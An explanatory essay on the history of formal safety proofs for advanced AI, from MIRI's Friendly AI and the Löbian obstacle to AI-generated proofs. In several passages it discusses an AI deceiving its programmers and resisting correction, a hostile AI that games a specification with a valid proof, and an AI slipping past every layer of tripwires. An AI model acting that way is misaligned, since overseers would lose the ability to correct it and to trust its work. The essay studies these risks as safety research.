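# From Human-Proven Friendly AI to AI-Generated Safety Proofs, 2014 to 2025

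## Friendly AI, formal proof and who does the proving

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will stay within stated bounds if the argument's assumptions hold. People who want such proofs for advanced AI have disagreed about who should produce them. Around 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that before building a smarter-than-human AI, people must understand formally why it will behave well, and that they could not safely leave this work to machines. From 2022 a different group proposed that AI systems would write the models, programs and proofs, and people would check a small part of the result.

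### Friendly AI

The older position developed around the term "Friendly AI", with a capital F, which means a very capable AI whose designers have given it goals that are, and remain, good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI (the Singularity Institute until 2013), coined the term. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he defined a Friendly AI as one that takes "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" once it can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and continues to do so however far it advances. This definition specifies the AI's behaviour but leaves its inner design open. Copying the human instinct for friendship into a machine would be one attempt at it, though not obviously a good one.

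Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "however far it advances". An AI that is good at programming can improve its own code, and each improved version is better able to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky added that an AI can gain computing power by adding hardware, and that transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, so AIs might pass the human level by an enormous margin, and quickly by human standards. One resulting design rule is that no safety measure may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a measure might work well for a while and would then fail completely. Another is that designers should assume nobody can constrain the AI by force. Safety therefore depends on giving the AI the right goals and making sure they survive every rewrite of its code.

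Rob Bensinger (2013), in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that programmers cannot leave this problem for the AI to solve once it is clever enough. He was replying to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who held that an AI confused enough to read "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused to become powerful. Bensinger answered that an AI can understand what people meant without caring about it. He distinguished the "seed" AI, which people write, from the superintelligence into which it rewrites itself. The superintelligence would fully understand the programmers' wishes but would act on whatever goals the seed passed down, and the programmers cannot consult it about how to write the seed because it does not exist yet.

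Telling the seed to become Friendly once it understands Friendliness doesn't help either. Somebody has to code the criteria the seed will use to recognise Friendliness, and if one of them is slightly wrong, the seed will aim for something else. Bensinger concluded that people could delegate most problems to a Friendly AI, but not the problem of writing a seed that becomes one.

The argument assumes that an AI might come to understand ordinary language late, perhaps only once it is superintelligent. A commenter who returned to the post a decade later observed that AI systems with a very good grasp of meaning already exist, and that people are using that grasp to adjust how the systems behave. This weakens the idea that a seed AI would be too crude to understand an instruction, but a system could still understand an instruction without having it as a goal.

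Even sympathetic readers at the time were unsure what "Friendly" covered. A LessWrong post titled *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (on that forum, to taboo a word is to stop using it and say what it means instead) collected several possible definitions: an AI with the motivations its makers specified, an AI that is provably friendly, and an AI whose motivations express an ideal extrapolation of human values. These definitions are not equivalent, since makers can specify the wrong motivations and a flawed extrapolation could still turn out well on the whole. Only the second involves proof. An AI could be Friendly without anyone having proved it, so the case for demanding a proof before launch also depended on Yudkowsky's argument for provably correct self-modification.

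### What a formal proof establishes

In 2001, when people asked Yudkowsky for a quick summary of Friendliness, he usually included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and warned that other people would understand the phrase but a young AI would not. The phrase is also too imprecise to prove a theorem about. A formal proof derives an exact claim from stated axioms, and a computer can check every step. In a safety proof, the central part of that claim is a specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do.

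A heater is enough to show the parts. Once a minute, a controller runs three lines:

```
read the room temperature t
if t ≤ 20, run the heater for the next minute
if t > 20, keep the heater off for the next minute
```

One specification concerns only the program and requires the heater to run in a given minute exactly when the reading was 20 degrees or lower. The proof has two cases, one for each branch, and covers every possible reading, while a tester could try only some of them.

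Usually, though, people care about the room. Suppose the specification is that no reading ever exceeds 21 degrees. The program alone cannot settle this, because nothing in the three lines describes how rooms warm up. The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment against which someone can predict the system's effects. Write Tₙ for the temperature at reading n, and assume the following:

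- the thermometer is accurate, and the room starts at 21 degrees or below;
- in a minute with the heater on, the room warms by at most one degree, so Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Tₙ + 1;
- in a minute with the heater off, the room does not warm, so Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Tₙ.

Suppose some reading Tₙ is at most 21. If it is 20 or below, the heater runs, and the next reading is at most 20 + 1 = 21. If it is above 20, the heater stays off, and the next reading is no higher than this one, so it is also at most 21. Since the starting temperature is at most 21, and each reading within that limit is followed by another within it, no reading ever exceeds 21.

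This proof is valid, but two things can still go wrong. Sunlight through a window may warm the room to 23 with the heater off, in which case the proof relied on a false assumption in its world model. Or the householder may replace the program with one that never turns the heater on. That program also meets the specification, but it lets the pipes freeze in January, because the specification wrongly left out something the householder wanted.

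Yudkowsky had an illustration that separates the two in much the same way, on an imaginary planet where the side of the road on which to drive is a violent political issue. Dexters want everyone on the right and Sinisters want everyone on the left, but underneath both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. A Friendly traffic controller, Yudkowsky said, sends cars to whichever side in fact minimises accidents. "Minimise accidents" is the specification, and the facts about the two sides belong to the world model. (Real moral disputes are rarely so obliging, as he admitted.)

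Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked readers to imagine that the Singularity Institute had a formal argument for its AI's Friendliness and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, in a passage reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Karnofsky conceded that he had no tight argument for the figure. He pointed to a comment expressing a similar concern by Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, who feared that people would show a design to be safe and then discover that their formal definition of safety was mistaken. The number is a guess, but the worry is sound, and a hundred more checkers would not remove it, because they would be checking the derivation while the error lay in the definition of safety.

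*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong critique from January 2013, pointed out another gap, between the design and its implementation. It argued that engineers who implement a provably friendly design will make compromises and errors, so the system they switch on will not be provably friendly and will need the same safety protections as an unproven design. In the heater example, a relay might stick. The proof could in principle be extended to cover the relay, but that would require more assumptions about relays. The dispute over Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems (2023) is about how far proofs can be extended in this way.

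### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. It checks that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of rules, and it rejects the whole proof if any line fails. Checking takes no insight, and the work grows roughly with the length of the proof.

Finding a proof is harder than checking it. At each step there are many legal moves, and nearly all of them lead nowhere. With ten choices at each of fifty steps there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, but a checker given the right one has only fifty lines to check. Factoring has the same asymmetry. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trial, starting from 2, will make 22 failed divisions by primes before reaching 83, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Proof search is often harder than this,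 because the searcher may have to invent an intermediate claim that appears nowhere in the question.

There is also a theoretical limit. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, and similar results rule out a general test for almost any interesting behaviour. A reader of Bensinger's post wondered whether asking if an AI will ever "run off the rails" might be hopeless for the same reason. Another commenter replied, correctly I think, that nobody needs a test that works on all programs.

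 They need one program that provably has the behaviour they want, and they are free to write it with the proof in mind.

Because checking is mechanical, whoever writes a proof need not be trustworthy. The checker would give the same result for the heater proof if it came from a rival, a liar or a random process. People could therefore consider accepting safety proofs from an AI that nobody trusts. They would still have to trust the checker and the axioms, which is why checkers are small enough to inspect. They would also have to trust that the claim being proved is the right one. Another commenter under Bensinger's post remarked that automatic proof doesn't help if what you think you need to prove isn't what you need to prove. This problem is more pressing with an untrusted author, because a hostile one who supplies both the program and the proof can look for a program that meets the specification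 but does harm in a way the specification doesn't rule out.

### Three senses of "provably Friendly"

The same comment thread contains a distinction that bears on everything later. A reader, Knave, had called the post brilliant and suggested that a proof about a seed AI's future philosophical ability might first require a good deal of philosophical progress from people. The reply opens with thanks for the praise, so its writer is evidently Bensinger. "Provably Friendly", it points out, might mean any of these:

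- People can prove, without using a superintelligence, that the superintelligence is or will be Friendly.
- The superintelligence can prove to itself that it is Friendly. People may be unable to follow this proof. It matters during self-modification, when a Friendly AI about to make a major edit to its own code would first confirm that the edit will not make it unfriendly.
- The superintelligence can prove to people that it is Friendly. Persuading them is not enough, and neither is handing them a sound proof. The proof has to persuade them because it is sound, so they must be able to understand and verify it with enormous confidence.

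Bensinger's account of proof by people allowed help from weaker AIs that were in no danger of improving themselves explosively, but Bensinger saw that this created a dilemma. An AI weak enough to be safe might not be smart enough to find the right answer, while a stronger one would be more useful but also more dangerous, because nobody had yet worked out how to make it Friendly. The objection was mainly to relying on a machine powerful enough to do damage, rather than to using computers at all.

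Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff addressed the AI's proof to itself in a technical draft published the same year, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. People do the work of understanding when they design the agent to require such proofs of itself, and nobody reads each proof as the agent produces it.

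Bensinger expected less from the AI's proof to people. Many in this circle favoured "indirect normativity", in which people build an AI to work out what is good instead of spelling it out themselves, and he doubted that most of them expected a proof from the AI to play a major part in verifying the result. His standard requires people both to be confident that a proof is valid and to follow it, but a proof checker can separate these demands. Someone can be confident that a million-line proof is valid without following any of it, provided they understand the claim at the end and the assumptions at the start. The proposals of the 2020s rely heavily on that separation. Their proofs also tend to be about something the AI has produced, such as a plan, a controller or a piece of software, instead of the AI's own goals. None of the three senses quite covers such proofs.

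Four questions about each proposal are more useful than whether the AI is "provable": who writes the world model, who writes the specification, who finds the proof, and what people must understand. A householder who does everything by hand must understand everything. If a machine finds the proof, the householder needs to understand only the 21-degree limit and the assumptions about the room. If a machine also writes the world model, the householder must judge whether its description of the room is true, which a proof checker cannot help with.

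The earliest case is Yudkowsky's argument for provably correct self-modification, which MIRI's research agenda followed in 2014. The idea that the machine might supply the proof is nearly as old. David "davidad" Dalrymple's open agency architecture dates from 2022 and 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's paper on provably safe systems from 2023, and the "guaranteed safe AI" framework from 2024. Since 2024, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to build such a system. The programme changed course in late 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude produced proofs about 123 software libraries.

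## Yudkowsky's argument for provably correct self-modification

Yudkowsky's argument for proof starts with a seed AI that rewrites its own program repeatedly, until it is too far ahead of its programmers for them to correct it. If such an AI has good goals, it has a reason to keep them. In the usual illustration, Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. The danger is that the AI will change its goals by accident, through a rewrite it expects to be harmless.

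In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of positions from December 2008, Yudkowsky described two ways AI self-improvement could go. In the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Most of its changes are real improvements, but some shift its values. Once it is clever enough to guarantee that its rewrites preserve its values, it locks in whatever values it has by then. In the case he hoped for, the AI never makes a change that might alter its values, and this guarantee holds through a billion successive rewrites.

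Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to get a second try. Eight days earlier, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he had compared the problem to a nuclear reactor, which people can build but "can't ad-lib". In a sphere of plutonium past a certain threshold, neutron output can double in a tenth of a second even though each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last. Computers also run much faster than people can think, so he saw no reason to count on a warning.

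### A billion rewrites

Suppose each rewrite has a chance p of ruining the AI's goals, independently of the others. The goals survive one rewrite with probability 1 − p and N rewrites with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one rewrite ruins them is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is small this is very nearly 1 − e^(−pN), which depends only on pN, the expected number of failures. For a billion rewrites:

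| Chance of failure per rewrite (p) | Expected failures (pN) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 1,000 | all but certain |
| one in a billion | 1 | about 63% |
| one in a trillion | 0.001 | about 0.1% |

One failure in a million sounds very safe, but here it leaves a chance of survival of about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵.

Yudkowsky used this argument to answer critics of the Singularity Institute's plan. They thought he was holding out for perfect safety when a "heuristic" design, made of rules of thumb and precautions, might have a fair chance of success. He replied that nobody at the institute expected perfection, but that designers who are content with an apparent 40% chance never examine the problem closely enough to find that the real chance is about zero. The formula shows how the real chance could be that low. To have even a 40% chance of surviving a billion rewrites,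 an AI needs a failure rate below about one in 1.1 billion per rewrite, and designers relying on rules of thumb would not reach that rate by accident.

Testing can't practically show that p is below one in a trillion either. A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so this would take about three trillion trials without a failure, each able to reveal a subtle change in goals. In his post introducing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky ruled out statistical testing for the same reason, at least for changes to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals.

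The arithmetic is sound, but it has three inputs that a critic can dispute.

The argument depends partly on N, the number of times an AI rewrites itself. A commenter on the 2008 list pointed out that a machine which learns to optimise the loops in its code can apply that technique to its whole program once, and then gains nothing more from it. He expected machines to take over their own improvement gradually, perhaps with people still reviewing the code. An AI that made a thousand large, well-checked rewrites instead of a billion small ones could tolerate a failure rate per rewrite a million times higher.

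The second is the assumption that p stays constant. If the first rewrite carries a risk of one in a thousand and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below two in a thousand however many rewrites follow. An AI that gets better at programming might also get better at catching its own mistakes. Whether it would improve fast enough is an open question that can't be determined from the formula.

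The third is independence, which matters for the layers of defence that Yudkowsky's critics wanted, such as tripwires that halt the AI when it does something suspicious. If three layers each independently caught 99% of bad rewrites, they would cut p from one in a million to one in a trillion, moving the project from the top row of the table to the bottom. But another commenter expected an AI much cleverer than its makers to find a single hole through all the layers, in which case they would not fail independently and the calculation would not hold. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires only as a fallback, to show early on that a design was failing so that its makers could abandon it. He thought people who used them to patch the AI and carry on would be committing suicide.

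A MIRI researcher later illustrated the argument with a thought experiment about a careful scientist, running as a simulation on a computer, who tries to become superintelligent by making billions of small changes to his own mind. If he relies on ordinary human judgement, he either makes a mistake somewhere and ends up with different values, or works out how much confidence each change requires and gives up on most of them. The only way the researcher knew to reach that confidence for most of the changes was formal proof.

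### Errors that proofs share

In a September 2005 mailing-list comment, reproduced in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". An informal argument, by contrast, becomes less reliable with each step. He did not expect certainty from proof, since the axioms might be inconsistent. But if each rewrite comes with a valid proof from true axioms, the per-rewrite probability of failure, p, in the table drops out.

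What remains is the chance that something common to all the proofs is wrong. Call it q. If a mistake in the shared foundations is always fatal, the total risk is

q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ),

and as p goes to zero this shrinks to q. A 10% chance that the specification is wrong is still a 10% chance after a billion rewrites. It does not compound, but more proving does not reduce it, and if the specification is in fact wrong, every one of the billion successors inherits the mistake with a valid proof attached. Karnofsky's 90% was in effect a guess at q. Anyone who shares it will see little point in driving p towards zero until somebody has a better specification.

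People who use AI to write proofs have the same worry. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, calls a valid proof of a wrong statement "worse than no proof at all". That seems right when the proof persuades someone to switch on a system they would otherwise have left off.

Proofs share other, less obvious things besides specifications. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing a formally verified version of the compression library zlib with many generated inputs. The test found a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, in the runtime of Lean, the language and proof checker used for the verification. Lean programs rely on the runtime when they run, so a flaw there can affect other verified programs too.

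Even when code is proven correct, hardware can introduce independent errors. The proof assumes that the chip carries out the code as written, but a stray particle can flip a bit of memory. One of the institute's critics imagined an AI whose goal changes because of a single flipped bit. Yudkowsky's general reply to such worries was that self-modification at first happens inside a chip, which is close to deterministic, so strong guarantees are at least conceivable there. Engineers can also add error correction, but they would still have to keep the expected number of remaining harmful faults over the whole run well below one.

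### What the AI would prove, and who would find the proofs

Being inside a chip also limits what the proof has to cover. According to *What I Think, If Not Why*, the guarantee applies to the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, not to their consequences, much as the specification in the heater example covered only the program and not the room. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a closer parallel. Nobody could have proved from its code that it would beat Kasparov, but an engineer could have confirmed that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones. An AI with a sound criterion can recover from a failed plan by updating its picture of the world and trying again, but after a failed rewrite of the criterion itself, it would have no reason to try.

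This makes the proof easier by moving much of the difficulty into choosing a criterion whose pursuit is good for people. No proof about the code will show that the chosen criterion is a good one. Yudkowsky favoured indirect normativity, in which the AI works out what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. Stating that precisely is much harder than stating a rule about a thermometer.

Yudkowsky (2006) took chip design as his model. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he answered the halting-problem objection by noting that engineers can build chips that reliably multiply because they "deliberately use designs that they can understand". Civil engineers do the same with bridges, and can also leave a margin for error. He feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate working algorithms without knowing why the combination worked, and still believe the result was friendly.

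Machines already did much of the proving for chips. A processor of the time might have 155 million transistors, and its makers could not patch it after selling it. No program could prove such a design correct unaided, because there were too many possible proof steps to search, and people could not reliably check a proof with billions of steps. So people chose the lemmas, the intermediate claims that break a proof into manageable stretches, and machines verified the result. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI rewriting itself could do both jobs, finding proofs at least as efficiently as a human mathematician and checking them as reliably as a machine. He admitted in the 2005 comment that this might be as hard as building an AI, which was already the plan.

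So from the start, the running AI was meant to write the proofs for its own rewrites, while people had to understand why the first program would preserve its criterion. MIRI's later rule against delegation applied to that understanding, so a machine could still do a great deal of proving.

The tools are much better now than in 2005, when Yudkowsky could only hope for an AI that finds long formal proofs. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* highlights a formal proof in Lean that OpenAI posted alongside its human-readable proof settling a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the post, producing such formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. However, proofs about fluids do not require an AI to reason about its own successors.

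An AI that acts only on proofs is also less flexible, as Dai (2005) pointed out in *mathematical reasoning*, a post to the same mailing list that month. He had in mind designs such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which starts with a hand-written policy and replaces it only when it can prove the replacement better. Any starting policy assumes answers to some open mathematical questions. If the policy assumes that a certain cipher is hard to break, the AI cannot drop that assumption until it can prove the assumption false, however strong the informal evidence against it. Cryptographers like Dai routinely rely on informal evidence, because proving a cipher hard to break would require at least settling whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. A more powerful AI might settle the questions that matter in practice, but Dai doubted that anyone could count on this, since some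 natural questions may be impossible to settle from the usual axioms.

### What MIRI meant by "provably Friendly"

By 2013 many people thought MIRI was promising a mathematical guarantee that its AI would be good. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, denied this in the October post that reproduces the 2005 comment. He drew a comparison to cryptography, where people had been calling systems "provably secure" since 1979, when Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring a large number.

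Rabin's proof was correct, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message, which Rabin's formal definition of security had not allowed for. Other attackers have read secrets from a computer's power consumption, which such proofs usually leave out. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 a team published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof, but the proof contained an error nobody had spotted, and another team broke the scheme two years later.

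Muehlhauser concluded that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be fully certain that the specification captures everything people care about or that the reasoning contains no mistake. He thought friendliness would be harder to specify correctly than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at. He wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" and that he could find no example of Yudkowsky using it. If Yudkowsky ever had, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world.

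A year later Muehlhauser added some passages that a reader had sent him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. That December he had called for a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and said he saw no other way to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. The misunderstanding therefore had some basis, although the December passage applies the proof to self-modification, where Muehlhauser said it belonged.

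MIRI's slogan, blunter than the rest of the post, was that a Friendly AI "might work" if people prove it correct and "definitely won't work" if they don't. The examples from cryptography strongly support the first claim but not the second, since plenty of unproven software works. The second claim depends on the compounding argument, which is only as strong as its assumptions about N, p and independence. Muehlhauser also softened the second claim in a footnote, where he allowed that people might need to verify only the top layer of an AI, the part that controls the rest.

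### The Löbian obstacle

Anyone who tries to design an AI that rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite is safe soon runs into a logical problem, which faster computers don't solve.

Let T be the formal system in which the AI proves things, and assume that T is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. □φ means "T proves φ". T can express this about itself because a proof is a finite string of symbols, which arithmetic can encode as a number. An agent A takes an action only if T proves the action safe. A is considering whether to build a successor B that follows the same rule and uses the same T.

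1. By its own rule, A may build B only if T proves that building B is safe.
2. A cannot check B's future actions one at a time. B may be cleverer than A and will meet situations that A has not foreseen, so A has to argue from B's rule.
3. By reading B's program, A can prove that if B takes an action b, then □(b is safe).
4. What A needs is the conclusion that if B takes b, then b is safe.
5. To get there, T must prove □(b is safe) → (b is safe), for every action b that B might consider.
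6. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So A can complete step 5 only for actions that T already proves safe, and for any other action A cannot rule out that B will mistakenly "prove" it safe and take it.

A cannot approve B, even though B is exactly as careful as A. This is the Löbian obstacle.

Löb's theorem seems odd because □φ → φ means only that φ is true if T proves it, which anyone who uses T already believes. The theorem follows quickly from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T* be T with the added axiom "φ is false". T* then proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" to it causes no contradiction, so T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem,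 T* is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

A designer outside the system who believes in T can reason that A is safe because A acts only on proofs in T. The obstacle is that A cannot reason about B in the same way.

One repair is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus axioms that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve a successor using T₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₈. After a hundred rewrites, the latest agent uses plain T and cannot approve a successor by this method. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) calls this stepping down undesirable. It is a serious flaw in a method meant for self-improvement, because each rewrite leaves the AI able to prove less.

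A graduate student with experience in program verification questioned on LessWrong whether the obstacle mattered, arguing that existing tools prove useful things about complicated programs every day and that an AI is free to choose rewrites that are easy to analyse. A MIRI researcher replied that those tools rely on following the workings of a particular program. The first AI, in the researcher's view, needs grounds for confidence in its millionth successor, which the 999,999th will design on principles that neither the first AI nor its makers understand. It can therefore rely only on the general argument that each AI in the chain builds only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks that reasoning.

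The student was not satisfied and wanted a concrete example of a system running into the obstacle. The researcher could offer only toy models, because nobody could yet write down a real AI of the relevant kind. The reply explains why ordinary verification would not be enough for a long chain of increasingly intelligent successors, but it does not show that the chain must depend on formal proof.

### Tiling agents and probabilistic reflection

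*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* showed that the obstacle is not absolute. One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions uses an endless sequence of progressively weaker systems, each of which proves that the next is sound. The agent still loses logical strength at every rewrite, but it never runs out. The draft extends its results to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. Its abstract describes the underlying puzzles as "only partially addressed".

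Two larger problems remained open. The first is that a design in which one component suggests actions and another verifies them does not carry over to an agent that weighs probabilities, as any agent in the real world must. Logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. If B has a valid proof that an action is safe, nothing else that A knows can invalidate it. But a probability can change with new evidence. B might judge an action 99% safe on its evidence while A, knowing one more fact, would put it at 20%. The second problem is limited computing power. An agent that cannot find the best action needs some standard for accepting a good one. Yudkowsky thought that "good enough" was too weak a standard and that Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs was underspecified.

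Paul Christiano, who was working with MIRI on these questions, tried a different approach. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano proposed that a system might still assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the central condition, in which P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ and 'φ' is the name of the sentence φ inside the system:

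if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between two bounds, in other words, the system is certain that it does.

The only probability the system can consistently assign to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" is 30%. If it assigned 20%, the condition would make it certain that its probability was below 30%. That is the sentence's claim, so the system would have to assign the sentence 100%. If it assigned 40%, it would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to assign it zero. At exactly 30%, the system can place its own probability within any margin around 30%, however narrow, but cannot tell which side of 30% it falls on. It gives a 30% chance to its probability being slightly below 30%, which matches the probability it assigns to the sentence.

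Christiano brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved one version after another unworkable. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed to hold up. It showed that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one. Nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it to approve a successor, and Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle remained.

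Readers also found that an agent using such probabilities can have consistent beliefs about itself and still make bad decisions. One reader described an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a certain sentence is true. The agent gives the sentence a probability of 10%, so the gamble looks worth about 9. But Christiano's condition also permits the agent to be practically certain that it will take the 5, and to believe that if it did gamble, the sentence would more likely than not be true. That belief makes the gamble look worth less than 5, so the agent takes the sure payoff. Since it never gambles, it never finds out that the belief was wrong.

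MIRI's list of publications includes a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in HOL, a logic that several proof checkers use.

Some sympathetic readers doubted that the work would matter. One commenter on the tiling draft thought there were perhaps ten billion equally plausible models of a self-improving AI, so the paper was very unlikely to have picked a relevant one. He suggested that it might be better to wait until the form of advanced AI was clearer. Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would look nothing like the agents in the paper. He compared them to a theoretical machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. That machine is very different from Deep Blue, he argued, but someone who cannot describe it is confused about chess and has no hope of building a practical player. He allowed that self-modification might differ from chess in this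 respect.

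## MIRI's 2014 agenda and its later position on proof

MIRI's research agenda, published the following year, also used chess as its main comparison. In that agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014) set out six research topics that people could start on even if smarter-than-human AI was decades away. They later revised it as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The two versions differ in their explanation of why people should do this work themselves.

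Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and the word has since largely replaced "Friendly". They saw three challenges in building one: making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying good goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

### What people had to understand first

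In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a program that evolved electronic circuits by variation and selection. They had set it to evolve an oscillator, and it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The circuit's output oscillated, so it would have passed a simple test, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

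Soares and Fallenstein expected a smarter-than-human system to find far stranger solutions than this one. They therefore thought that extensive testing plus a gut feeling was not enough, and that people also needed a "formal understanding" of why the system would behave well. They divided this into two parts:

1. precisely what problem the system is for;
2. precisely why this practical system can be expected to solve that problem.

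Nobody could begin the second part without a practical smarter-than-human system to study, so the agenda covered only the first.

Chess shows how much the first part includes. A programmer who can define checkmate may still have no idea how a program should look for it. The missing concept is the game tree. A program could label every finished game as a win, loss or draw, then work backwards, marking a position as winning if at least one move from it leads to a position that is losing for the opponent. This procedure would play perfect chess, but no computer could finish it. Programmers can still use it to understand what their shortcuts are for. Counting the pieces on each side, for example, gives a rough estimate of the value that the full tree would assign to the position.

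Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess in 1950, when he described it in terms of trees and backtracking. Those ideas were not obvious beforehand. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine can calculate because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last. No move in chess does, so he thought only a thinking being could play. He was right that the Turk had a man inside, but wrong that a machine could not play chess.

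In its 2014 agenda, MIRI admitted that practice sometimes comes before theory, and that people might build a superintelligence out of heuristics without knowing why it worked. It claimed that people would probably be unable to align such a system. The success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks whose inner workings people understand poorly, bears out MIRI's fear about how AI would develop, but it doesn't settle whether MIRI was right about alignment.

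Several of the open problems concern the world model and the specification. Suppose people want an AI to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and define diamond by its atomic structure. The AI may predict its environment with a program that contains nothing labelled "atom", or may come to model the world with quantum physics instead. Even a precise definition of diamond is then useless until someone specifies which features of the model count as carbon atoms, and there was no general method for doing so.

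Soares and Fallenstein planned for the AI to build its own world model and learn most of its specification, with people supplying the theory of how to do both properly. They thought that writing down an operator's full intentions was implausible even for simple tasks, just as nobody can write a rule that picks out photographs of cats, though a system can learn one from examples. But a system can also learn the wrong rule. If people label scenes of happy humans "good" and scenes of suffering humans "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be to value human-shaped things that look happy, and the AI might fill the world with smiling animatronics. To avoid this, it would need to notice that the examples never distinguished people from animatronics, and ask.

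### Research that people could not leave to machines

Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular rather than AI in general. They also required that the research could not "be safely delegated to machines". They left out program verification, the field that proves software correct, because it already had a thriving community, though they called its techniques "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs.

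One of the two main reasons for their rule on delegation was that the machine might be untrustworthy. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so by default a very intelligent agent has an incentive to deceive its programmers and resist correction. It would be foolish to ask such an agent to design a method for making agents accept correction. Computer vision is different, because an agent with poor eyesight has its own reasons to improve it and will tend to do so.

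The other reason, which would hold even for an honest machine, is that people who don't understand a task can't tell whether they have asked for the right thing. Probability theory, for example, defines exactly how an ideal reasoner should revise its beliefs given new evidence, so people could ask an AI for faster and faster approximations to that ideal. Without the theory, they could ask only for "good ways" to revise beliefs and would have no standard for judging the answer.

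The first version of the agenda gives these reasons in a section called "Research that Cannot be Delegated". Soares and Fallenstein also argue there that "modern knowledge is not sufficient even for an indirect approach", in which people would build a system that makes good enough decisions, confine it to areas where they trust it, and let it work out a better theory of decisions, perhaps by asking what humans would have wanted. People would first need to understand the obstacles well enough to be confident that the system would carry out this method correctly.

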